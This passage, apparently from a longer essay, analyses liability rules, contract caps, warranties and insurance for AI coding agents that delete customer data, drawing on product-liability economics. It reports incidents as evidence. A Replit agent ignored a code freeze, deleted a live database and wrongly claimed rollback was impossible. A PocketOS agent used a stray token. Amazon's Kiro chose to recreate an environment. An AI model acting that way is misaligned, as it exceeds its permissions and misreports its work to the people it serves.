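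Customers may also misjudge the size of the risk. If they thought the safeguard would save them $50 a year instead of $250, they wouldn't pay the $150 it costs. According to Daughety and Reinganum, Michael Spence showed in 1977 that a competitive market without liability provides the wrong level of care if consumers underestimate or overestimate safety. Under strict liability, the provider pays the actual losses, so customers' beliefs no longer affect whether it adds the safeguard.

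Customers may not underestimate this risk. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study in which people overestimated unlikely product risks and underestimated likely ones, and a deletion is an unlikely event that attracts alarming headlines. But customers who overestimate the danger of every agent use agents less, and still don't reward the provider that makes its own agent safer.

#### Selling a guarantee

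A provider could try to overcome customers' doubts by selling a guarantee to cover their losses. Daughety and Reinganum explain that this may not work because everyone uses the same agent, so a customer who chooses a cheaper plan without the guarantee gets the same safety as one who pays for it. If most customers choose the cheaper plan, the guarantee gives the provider little reason to invest in safety.

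The guarantee would also appeal most to the customers who are most expensive to cover. In the earlier example, a customer with a backup expects to lose $10 a year to deletions, and a customer without one expects to lose $250. If equal numbers of both bought the guarantee, the provider could break even by charging $130. But customers with backups would refuse to pay that, so the provider would have to charge $250. It could offer partial cover to attract the careful customers, but it would then pay only part of their losses and have less incentive to make the agent safer.

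The premise that customers can't price the risk is convincing when the customers are individuals or small firms. A bank with its own security team can examine an agent's permissions and guardrails, though even it can't easily measure how often the model makes a rare mistake.

### Reputation and regulation

Bad publicity can cost a company far more than a court judgment would. Polinsky and Shavell note that Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an *E. coli* outbreak. By comparison, $28,800 per deletion is small. If only one deletion in 50 reached the news and the others cost the provider no business, the publicised one would have to cost it $1.44 million to average $28,800 per deletion. A provider with $1 billion in annual revenue would lose $2 million in sales if it lost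 0.2% of its business.

This makes the fourth premise the most doubtful of the five, at least for large providers. But Polinsky and Shavell also accept that markets respond weakly to harms that are small, infrequent, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Many deletions fit that description. For example, a freelancer who loses a week's work may blame the agent, the hosting company or their own instructions, and may not tell anyone.

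Bad publicity can also hurt the wrong company. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study later attributed the acceleration to drivers. Headlines about PocketOS named Claude, but Cursor supplied the guardrails and Railway's server deleted the backups. A tool vendor that isn't named in the headlines has less reason to worry about its next failure.

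Reputation can also discourage openness. According to Daughety and Reinganum, a firm with no liability has no financial reason to tell customers about a danger it discovers after selling a product. A firm liable for failing to warn does have a reason, provided the danger is large compared with the cost of the warning. This matters for agents because a provider may receive dozens of reports of the same fault before most customers hear of one.

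Regulators could make up for weak market pressure. Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability relies partly on close supervision of products such as drugs and aircraft, but coding agents face nothing like a drug's four phases of clinical trials. Regulators may also set the wrong standard. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) attributes the shortcomings of regulation in its model to regulators' lack of knowledge. An agency's detailed rule about confirmation prompts might be outdated within a year.

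Certification is another possibility. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that act inside their users' accounts on other companies' platforms. Some of the harm falls on the platform and other people, so the agent's provider gains only part of the value of reducing risk and invests too little in safety. The paper proposes guaranteeing access for agents that meet verifiable standards and letting platforms refuse the rest. Providers would then need safe agents to do business. The paper's simulations illustrate the idea but don't measure its effect in any real dispute. Certification also requires that the platform can recognise an agent, whereas Railway's server accepted any request with a valid token.

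Claims by outsiders give providers some added incentive to build safer agents. A guardrail that stops an agent from using a password it happens to find may protect both the customer's database and a stranger's server, and the provider's terms don't cap what the provider owes the stranger. Polinsky and Shavell think liability to strangers is easier to justify than liability to customers, because strangers can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere.

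### Whether liability would make agents safer

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply, and found no measurable improvement in safety.

| Product | Change in liability | Safety | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly | Annual sales fell from 17,811 to 1,143 in a decade |
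| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about 2 to 217 a year | Vaccine unchanged | Price rose twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated |
| Cars | Product liability expanded between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths | Lawsuits may have hastened some improvements |

The aircraft case is the most worrying for agents. A 2008 study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that strict liability had increased accidents, because it reduced sales of new planes and people kept flying older ones. If liability made a safer agent too expensive, some users might instead run an unsupported open-source agent with no guardrails.

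The libertarian Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the related concern that if courts judge unfamiliar risks more harshly, companies will have less reason to develop new products that are safer overall but create an unfamiliar kind of risk. An agent that fixes security holes overnight might prevent more damage than it causes, but a jury hearing a case about a database it deleted would see only that loss.

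Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence is too thin to justify abolishing a body of law, and doubt that any other could meet Polinsky and Shavell's standard of proof. They also argue that people wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it accountable, whatever the effect on safety. This second argument supports compensating PocketOS but doesn't show that compensation would make future agents safer.

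The three industries are also poor guides to how liability would affect agents. Pilots study the safety records of their aircraft, and regulators supervise planes, cars and vaccines closely, so liability had less room to improve safety. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that liability's effect may be greater for other products. A provider can also change an agent much faster than a manufacturer can develop a new vaccine, and can often release a fix for a known fault within a month of becoming liable for it.

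#### Legal costs and endless prompts

Polinsky and Shavell's point about cost is harder to answer. They estimate, from studies of tort cases in general, that each dollar a victim receives requires about another dollar in legal and administrative costs. Suppose an agent causes 20 deletions a year and the safeguard prevents five. Strict liability leads the provider to build it, for a net gain to society of $100,000. But the provider must also pay $750,000 for the other 15 deletions. If transferring that money costs another $750,000, society ends up $650,000 worse off than if the provider had faced no liability and left the safeguard out.

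A negligence rule would reduce that cost. A provider that had built the safeguard would normally owe nothing for the remaining 15 deletions, so fewer customers would sue. Alternatively, a contract could require the provider to make a fixed payment when the agent's own logs showed a particular failure, which should cost far less to administer than a lawsuit.

Liability could also lead a provider to ask for confirmation too often. The provider would pay for deletions but not for the time users spend answering prompts, and it could blame users for any action they approved. Competition should limit this, because users see every prompt and can switch to an agent that wastes less of their time. Deletion risks are harder to compare, so the market is likely to correct excessive prompting sooner than a missing safeguard. A court could also help by giving little weight to an approval if the agent had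 asked for hundreds that day.

### Precautions that only the customer can take

Full provider liability could make customers less careful. In the example with 1,000 customers, a $100 backup reduces a customer's expected loss from $250 to $10 a year. If the provider had to pay for every deletion, whatever the customer did, the backup would save the customer nothing. A customer who cared only about money would stop paying for it, and the combined expected cost of deletions and backups would rise from $110 to $250 per customer.

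Real customers wouldn't become that careless, because damages rarely cover everything. PocketOS would surely have preferred a recent backup to a claim against Anysphere. The prospect of damages may have a greater effect on precautions that slow people down every day, such as creating a separate token for each task or reading a command before approving it.

The vendor's care and the customer's care have to be judged together. *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution* (Dharmapala and Hoffmann 2002) studies accidents in which one side's precaution also changes the cost of the other's. Agents fit this description well, because an agent that lists exactly what a command will delete makes the customer's review quick, while one that produces hundreds of vague prompts makes careful review almost impossible. If Alexey Grigorev's agent had listed the live course platform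 among the things it was about to destroy, he would have needed only a few seconds to notice the mistake.

Strangers can take precautions too, such as replacing a leaked password. Shavell proved that when the victims are strangers, no liability rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm done can give both of them the right incentives in every respect. A company decides how carefully to work and how much to sell, while the owner of a server that an agent might enter decides how well to protect it and how much to use it. To get all of these decisions right, each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible under a rule that only divides the loss between them. When the victims are customers who know the risk, more than one rule can give both sides the right incentives, because the customers can take the risk into account before they buy.

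### Comparing liability rules

How well a liability rule works depends on what customers know. Shavell compared the rules for services that customers buy one at a time, assuming that courts make no mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing.

| What customers know | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability, unless the customer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider's risk | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
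| Only the average risk | Inefficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| They misjudge the average risk | Inefficient | Inefficient | Efficient |

A negligence rule fails in the last row because customers still bear the losses from accidents that careful providers can't prevent. If customers underestimate those losses, they use the service too much.

The results change for products that customers buy once and use repeatedly, such as a lawnmower. Under strict liability, the owner has no reason to mow less often, because the manufacturer pays for the accidents. A flat monthly subscription to an agent has the same problem. If the provider charged per task, it could include each task's expected loss in the price, and customers would have a reason to avoid risky tasks that weren't worth the price.

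Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, found that when consumers underestimate their losses, strict liability is the best rule in a competitive market, but negligence is better if firms have enough market power. A firm with market power already sells too little, and strict liability reduces its sales further by adding the cost of accidents to the price. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so this result may apply to agents.

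A negligence rule gives customers good reasons to protect themselves and spares a careful provider from paying for unavoidable accidents, but it requires courts to decide what counts as careful. Daughety and Reinganum show that when safety requires a large fixed investment, as agent safeguards often do, its efficient level depends on consumer demand and competition as well as on the cost of the precaution. Courts can't easily work out that level, though they can more easily decide whether a provider left out a common precaution, such as asking before an irreversible deletion.

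**Shared fault** divides the loss according to each side's carelessness, but it influences behaviour only if the shares are large enough. If a court reduced damages by 30% for a customer without a backup, that customer's expected loss would be $75 a year, less than the backup's $100 cost. Making customers bear everything a backup would have saved can weaken the provider's incentive to prevent deletions. With 10,000 customers, they would spend $1 million on backups. The provider would then face claims of only $2,000 for each of 50 deletions, or $100,000 in all, and would skip a $150,000 safeguard that could have prevented them all.

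**Liability limited to failures within the provider's control** would make the provider pay for specific events its software should prevent, even without proof that it was careless. These include running a command without approval the user required, ignoring a written prohibition, and using a credential the user hadn't supplied for the task. The customer would bear losses from commands they approved and from commands that ran without approval because they had switched approvals off.

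Under that rule, Grigorev would bear his own loss, because the agent announced the destroy command and he let it run. Jason Lemkin would have a claim, because he had prohibited changes. PocketOS would also have a claim over the stray token, though a court could reduce its damages because its backups were old. William Baude's case would depend on whether, according to the logs, the agent misread his request or he had approved the deletion.

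This rule fits the argument best, because it makes providers liable where they are likely to be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost and leaves customers responsible for their own precautions. The rule's weak point is its definition of control. A provider could attribute every deletion to permissions the customer chose, while the customer could attribute it to the model the provider trained. A short list of events that both sides could check in the logs would avoid much of that dispute, but it would miss new kinds of failure. A provider could also change its default settings so that customers made more of the decisions.

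The provider's liability could still have a limit. In the original example, a cap of $30,000 per deletion would be enough to make the $150,000 safeguard pay for itself. That is 25 times the $1,200 cap, but $20,000 less than the customer's loss.

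## How providers have behaved under the present terms

Replit and Railway both changed their products within days of a customer losing data. This suggests that the terms weaken providers' incentives less than the argument predicts, since a company that owed little for a deletion would otherwise have little reason to change its product afterwards. But the changes were familiar precautions that either company could have adopted earlier, so they also fit the claim that providers spend too little on safety until a loss becomes public.

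### Replit

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Jason Lemkin's own company, traces the deletion mainly to Replit's use of one database for both development and live data, which nobody at SaaStr had realised. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, a simpler way to restore a project, and a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation, which should make the agent less likely to tell a user that a rollback is impossible. The separate databases began as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

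Masad promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" in a post of 20 July 2025, quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The promise was modest, because a refund can't exceed what the customer has paid, and most providers' liability caps allow about that much anyway.

The new design still has gaps. SaaStr complained that Replit could not enforce a code freeze, the instruction the agent had broken. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app also applies structural changes in the development database, including deleted tables, to the live one. If an agent deletes the wrong table during development, publishing could therefore still destroy live records, although the user, unlike Lemkin, would have a chance to notice the mistake first.

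### Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic

Railway restored PocketOS's data, extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, and began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the company would also review how customers choose a token's permissions. The post mentions no payment to PocketOS.

Railway's website already delayed deletions, so extending the delay beyond the website took only days and probably cost little, though some customers' scripts relied on immediate deletion. Still, Railway didn't take this precaution until a customer's loss became news, much as the incentive argument would predict.

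Railway, the host, responded publicly faster than the companies that supplied the agent. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no comparable statement from Anysphere or Anthropic. They may still have acted, since a provider can retrain a model or tighten a guardrail without announcing it, and its lawyers may advise against discussing a fault while a customer is considering a claim. Railway also had an easier repair, because a server can delay every deletion by 48 hours, but nobody can promise that a model will never again try to delete the wrong thing.

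### Amazon and Kiro

In one disputed incident, Amazon both made the agent and suffered most of the damage. Its engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, on the company's own systems. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used went down for 13 hours.

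Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief, drew no customer inquiries, and affected only one service in one of 39 regions, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but didn't address the action Kiro had reportedly chosen.

Both explanations of the December incident could be correct. An engineer's role may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have used that access badly, as PocketOS's agent did with the token it found. Amazon's explanation resembles an attribution clause because it assigns responsibility for the agent's actions to whoever set the permissions.

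Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems but announced no change to Kiro itself. It said that it acted to learn from the incident, not because the impact was large. Amazon had to absorb the damage from its own agent and, at least publicly, chose a precaution that a careful customer would take. This lends some support to leaving responsibility for permissions with customers, though a freelancer, unlike Amazon, has no colleagues to review their access.

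*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates that rebuttal to 20 February 2026 and another, about outages on Amazon's shopping site, to 11 March. Amazon said in March that only one of the outages had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as unrelated to AI. A company that sells agents and investigates their failures has a reason to classify doubtful cases as human error, and outsiders can't check its classification without seeing the internal reviews.

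### Why these incidents are weak evidence

| Company | Role | Announced change | When | Payment to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Tool vendor and host | Separate databases, easier restoration, planning mode | Within 72 hours | Refund promised |
| Railway | Host | Delayed deletion of data and backups | Within days | None mentioned |
| Anysphere and Anthropic | Tool vendor and model provider | No statement seen by Tom's Hardware | – | None mentioned |
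| Amazon | Tool vendor, host and user | Peer review for access to live systems | By 20 February 2026 | No customer inquiries, by its account |

Four responses are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. Lemkin and Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, both published detailed complaints that spread widely. A freelancer with no audience might have received a form reply, and the public would not have known. The publicised cases therefore probably make providers look more responsive than they are.

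The companies also describe their own repairs, but none of these accounts includes the number of deletions per million tasks before and after. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Replit's new design cut deletions by 10% or by 90%.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Measuring how disclaimers affect safety would require similar providers with different amounts of liability to their customers, but the main providers' terms for individuals are nearly the same. Replit's quick repair shows that a provider can act without being liable, but not whether a liable provider would have separated the databases a year earlier.

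### What customers have been able to negotiate

Disclaimers would do less harm if customers could bargain for better terms, but the available figures suggest that few do. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an undated article by Mack for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet. It uses data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

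| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty of compliance with documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

AI vendors cap their own liability only slightly more often than other software companies do, so the caps mostly carry over from ordinary software contracts. The warranties differ much more. A vendor of conventional software can test whether a button does what the manual promises, but the vendor of a product built on a language model can't be nearly as sure how it will behave, and the contracts leave that risk with the customer. Anysphere's business contract, which warrants that the product will work as documented, would be unusual in this sample.

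Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, so the figures' margins of error can't be calculated. With a random sample of 50, the margin on the 17% would be about 10 percentage points, which would still leave it far below the 42% for other software. The margin on the 88% would be about 9 points, larger than the difference between the two groups on caps. Mack also writes that AI vendors' caps often fall below industry norms but gives no amounts, and the sample covers AI products in general, not only agents.

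Larger companies don't seem to have written many special terms either. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI rarely appeared. The search covered only publicly filed agreements, which in the United States are mostly contracts important enough for a listed company to disclose to investors. Many may have nothing to do with AI, and they would seldom include a company's subscription to a coding agent. The review is better evidence that lawyers have been slow to adapt than that customers tried and failed to get better terms.

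Vendors have become less willing to accept liability when customers ask them to. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), a law firm's notes from a conference, reports that buyers once routinely obtained unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality and exceptions to the exclusion of consequential damages, but that vendors now resist both when AI is involved. The firm also found that vendors often can't answer basic questions about their own products, which makes it harder for buyers to identify and choose safer ones.

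#### What law firms tell buyers to demand

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists a coding agent's deletion of a database among the losses that standard contracts exclude. It advises companies making large purchases to press for higher caps, wider indemnities, and the right to see the agent's logs. For buyers of off-the-shelf tools, who may be unable to negotiate, the practical advice is to keep the agent away from sensitive systems and require human review of irreversible actions, which leaves prevention to the customer. The firm expects vendors to offer better terms as adoption grows, as they did when SaaS was new.

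Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that, instead of renting an agent, a company could pay the vendor to carry out a task, such as processing invoices. The vendor would use its own agent and be responsible for the quality of the work, as an outsourcing firm is responsible for its staff. This would suit routine business processes better than programming, where the customer's instructions change frequently.

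Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends that companies hiring a consultant to install agents place responsibility with whoever controls the relevant decision. It also discusses "super caps", which are higher liability limits for particular kinds of loss. If a contract capped ordinary claims at $36,000 but set a super cap of $180,000 for destroyed data, a customer that lost $50,000 worth of data could recover the full amount unless an exclusion applied.

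The firm also suggests acceptance tests based on statistics, because one successful run proves little about an agent that behaves differently each time. Such tests work well for common errors but have to be enormous for rare deletions. To be 95% confident that an agent causes fewer than one harmful deletion in 100,000 tasks, a customer would have to watch it complete about 300,000 realistic tasks without causing any. Few customers could do that before signing. Mayer Brown accepts that neither side can model the risk well.

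Clifford Chance and Faegre Drinker sell contract advice, so they have a reason to emphasise gaps in standard terms. Neither names a vendor that has accepted the terms it recommends. Better terms may well exist in private agreements. The published exceptions are small, such as Google's slightly higher liability cap and the documentation warranties from Anysphere and OpenAI.

### Security companies that promised to pay

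Some software companies have accepted liability voluntarily. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) examined 14 "cyber warranties", in which security vendors promise to pay customers if the product fails to stop an attack. WhiteHat Security announced the first in 2014, offering a refund and up to $250,000 of the customer's costs. Later warranties promised as much as $5 million.

A warranty can help customers identify a good product, because offering one costs a vendor more if its product often fails. Woods tested this with 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five sold with a warranty averaged 4.81 out of 5 stars, compared with 4.46 for the rest. That fits the theory but doesn't establish that the warranties made anything safer. Customers who have never suffered an attack can't easily rate how well a product stops one, and a good vendor may simply have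 better customer service and more money for warranties.

The promises are also narrow. A backup company's warranty covers a ransom for unlocking files but not one for keeping stolen files secret, because backups can't prevent a leak. Many warranties require the customer to install and maintain the product in a set way. CrowdStrike has offered a warranty of up to $1 million since 2018, but it covers attacks that the product fails to stop, so it presumably would not have covered Delta's losses from CrowdStrike's own faulty update.

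Warranties have spread slowly even in the security business. In the market where they were most common, products with a warranty received only 22.8% of the ratings, and Woods found no security warranties for other kinds of software. Agent vendors seem unlikely to offer them widely without outside pressure.

### Insurance

An insurer could put some of the pressure on providers to be careful that customers can't. Suppose two agents differ only in how often they delete data, and the average customer loses $250 a year to deletions with one and $125 with the other. A single customer can't observe the difference, but an insurer with thousands of claims could. If it charged $125 less to cover the safer agent, customers would pay up to $125 more for that agent, and its provider would profit from being careful even if the contract disclaimed all liability.

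So far, insurers have focused more on limiting their exposure. Their general liability policies cover businesses against claims by outsiders. At insurers' request, Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Carrier Management (2026) quoted a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use three of these exclusions. One, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes some insurers' "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover whenever AI is involved.

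The new ISO exclusions change little for a deleted database, because general liability policies usually cover damage to tangible property and standard forms have long excluded electronic data. A company in PocketOS's position would more likely have relied on a cyber policy or on professional cover for technology firms. The law firm Fenwick explains that those policies covered AI only by implication, which left customers unsure whether they were covered. The general liability exclusions matter more if an agent's mistake injures someone or damages equipment.

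Insurers are beginning to offer policies for AI agents. In November 2026 Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized American businesses that covers their own losses and claims by outsiders. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists events that trigger the policy, including an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval. On that description, the policy would probably have covered Lemkin's loss. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the policy as a response to gaps in standard cyber and general liability cover.

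One practical objection to making providers liable for failures within their control is that nobody could define those failures precisely enough. Cowbell, an insurer, has now included similar events in a policy that it expects to pay claims under. However, it sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning outside the usual state approval process for rates and wording, and no court has yet had to decide what "authorised scope" means for an agent.

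Other companies are entering the same market. On 2 December the cyber insurer Coalition, where Woods works, announced policy additions that confirm and expand its cover for AI (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Harbor, a start-up that aims to help businesses manage the risks of deploying agents, launched publicly in October with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026).

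Whether any of this makes agents safer depends on how insurers set their prices, and no published figures seem to link premiums to particular safeguards. A discount for keeping backups or leaving approvals on would reward customers for being careful. To reward providers for being careful, insurers would have to charge different prices for different agents, which requires claims records for each product and perhaps each version of a model. A market only weeks or months old won't have those records.

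An insurer that compensates a customer can normally take over the customer's claim against the provider, but the liability cap in the provider's terms still applies. If the cap was $1,200 and Cowbell paid a customer $50,000, it could recover at most $1,200 from the provider and would have to spread the rest across its other customers' premiums.

### Liability and innovation in other industries

There is so little evidence from AI that the best measurements of how liability affects companies come from older industries. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level in their sample, liability costs raised research and development spending relative to firm size by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones.

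This counts against the claim that any increase in liability discourages new products. But it compares firms at one point in time, and a company that invents a lot may pay more for liability insurance because its products are new. More research also doesn't necessarily mean safer products, although the effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which would be expected if firms were redesigning products to avoid claims.

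#### Suppliers of medical implants

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case in which liability did serious damage. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material and had far more money. Fearing liability, other suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers in general.

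The researchers compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had themselves failed. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy materials elsewhere, which suggests that the loss of suppliers caused the decline, rather than a general loss of interest in implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

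Model providers are in a position rather like DuPont's. They sell a general-purpose component to many small companies, some of which couldn't pay a large judgment. If courts made Anthropic liable for every agent that a start-up built on its models, Anthropic might refuse to supply start-ups. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen. But implants brought DuPont only a small share of its revenue, while coding is among the main uses of large language models, so a provider would give up much more by leaving. The study is therefore a stronger argument for assigning liability carefully along the supply chain than for having none.

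#### Lawsuits against device makers

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major set of lawsuits, about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to regulators for a new product in the same category. Its competitors in that category slowed about half as much. Applications in other categories did not decline, patenting continued, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

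Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared to be safer. The study measured this partly by the share of reported problems that involved injury or death, which can fall simply because minor reports increase. It had no figures for how many patients used each device, so it couldn't calculate the risk per patient. The study also found more safety-related patents. It is the most direct evidence that lawsuits can make a product safer, and it suggests that they also cause real delays.

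Legal advice may explain part of the delay. Firms worried that a redesign would look like an admission that the old product was defective, so they waited for the lawsuits to finish. Seven years would be far too long to wait for repairs to a coding agent. Replit and Railway made theirs within days, and a liability rule that discouraged quick repairs could leave customers worse off. The rule that keeps repairs out of evidence reduces that risk, but Galasso and Luo note that it varies between states.

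The same study shows how much liability depends on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the American regulator let makers of some devices report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but the hidden reports had no such effect. Agent vendors' records of deletions are similarly hidden, so even a strict liability rule might reach only the failures that victims chose to publicise.

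### Legal pressure and software security

Evidence about software concerns security more than accidental damage, and most of it measures the effect of publicity. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) examines a 2002 California law that required companies to tell customers about data breaches and let customers sue those that didn't. The study used Internet Archive records to track which version of web server software 213,810 American firms ran each month. Older versions tend to contain known security holes, and firms that used them were more likely to suffer a breach.

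After the law, firms based in California ran server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days for the average firm. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The comparison may understate it, because the law also covered companies elsewhere with customers in California, so some firms in the comparison group had the same reason to update.

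Publicity had a much greater effect when it concerned a specific flaw in a vendor's own product. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. This resembles what happened at Replit and Railway, and is the best quantitative support for the view that reputation can partly substitute for liability. However, someone must first find the flaw and publish it. Security researchers look for and report software flaws for a living, but few people look for the conditions under which an agent deletes a database.

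Liability can also lead a vendor to take the wrong precautions. In Lam's (2015) theoretical model, a vendor liable for all damage spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the harm afterwards. Combining a minimum standard with partial liability works better because customers then have a reason to protect themselves too.

Because member states are adopting the European Union's new product liability rules at different times, researchers may eventually be able to compare agents as Murciano-Goroff compared web servers. But providers usually release the same agent in every country. A safeguard built for users in Germany would also protect users in Texas, and comparing the two would show no effect even if the rules had worked. The rules don't cover businesses' data, so if providers shared their records of deletions, researchers could instead check whether agents for consumers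 improved faster than agents for businesses.
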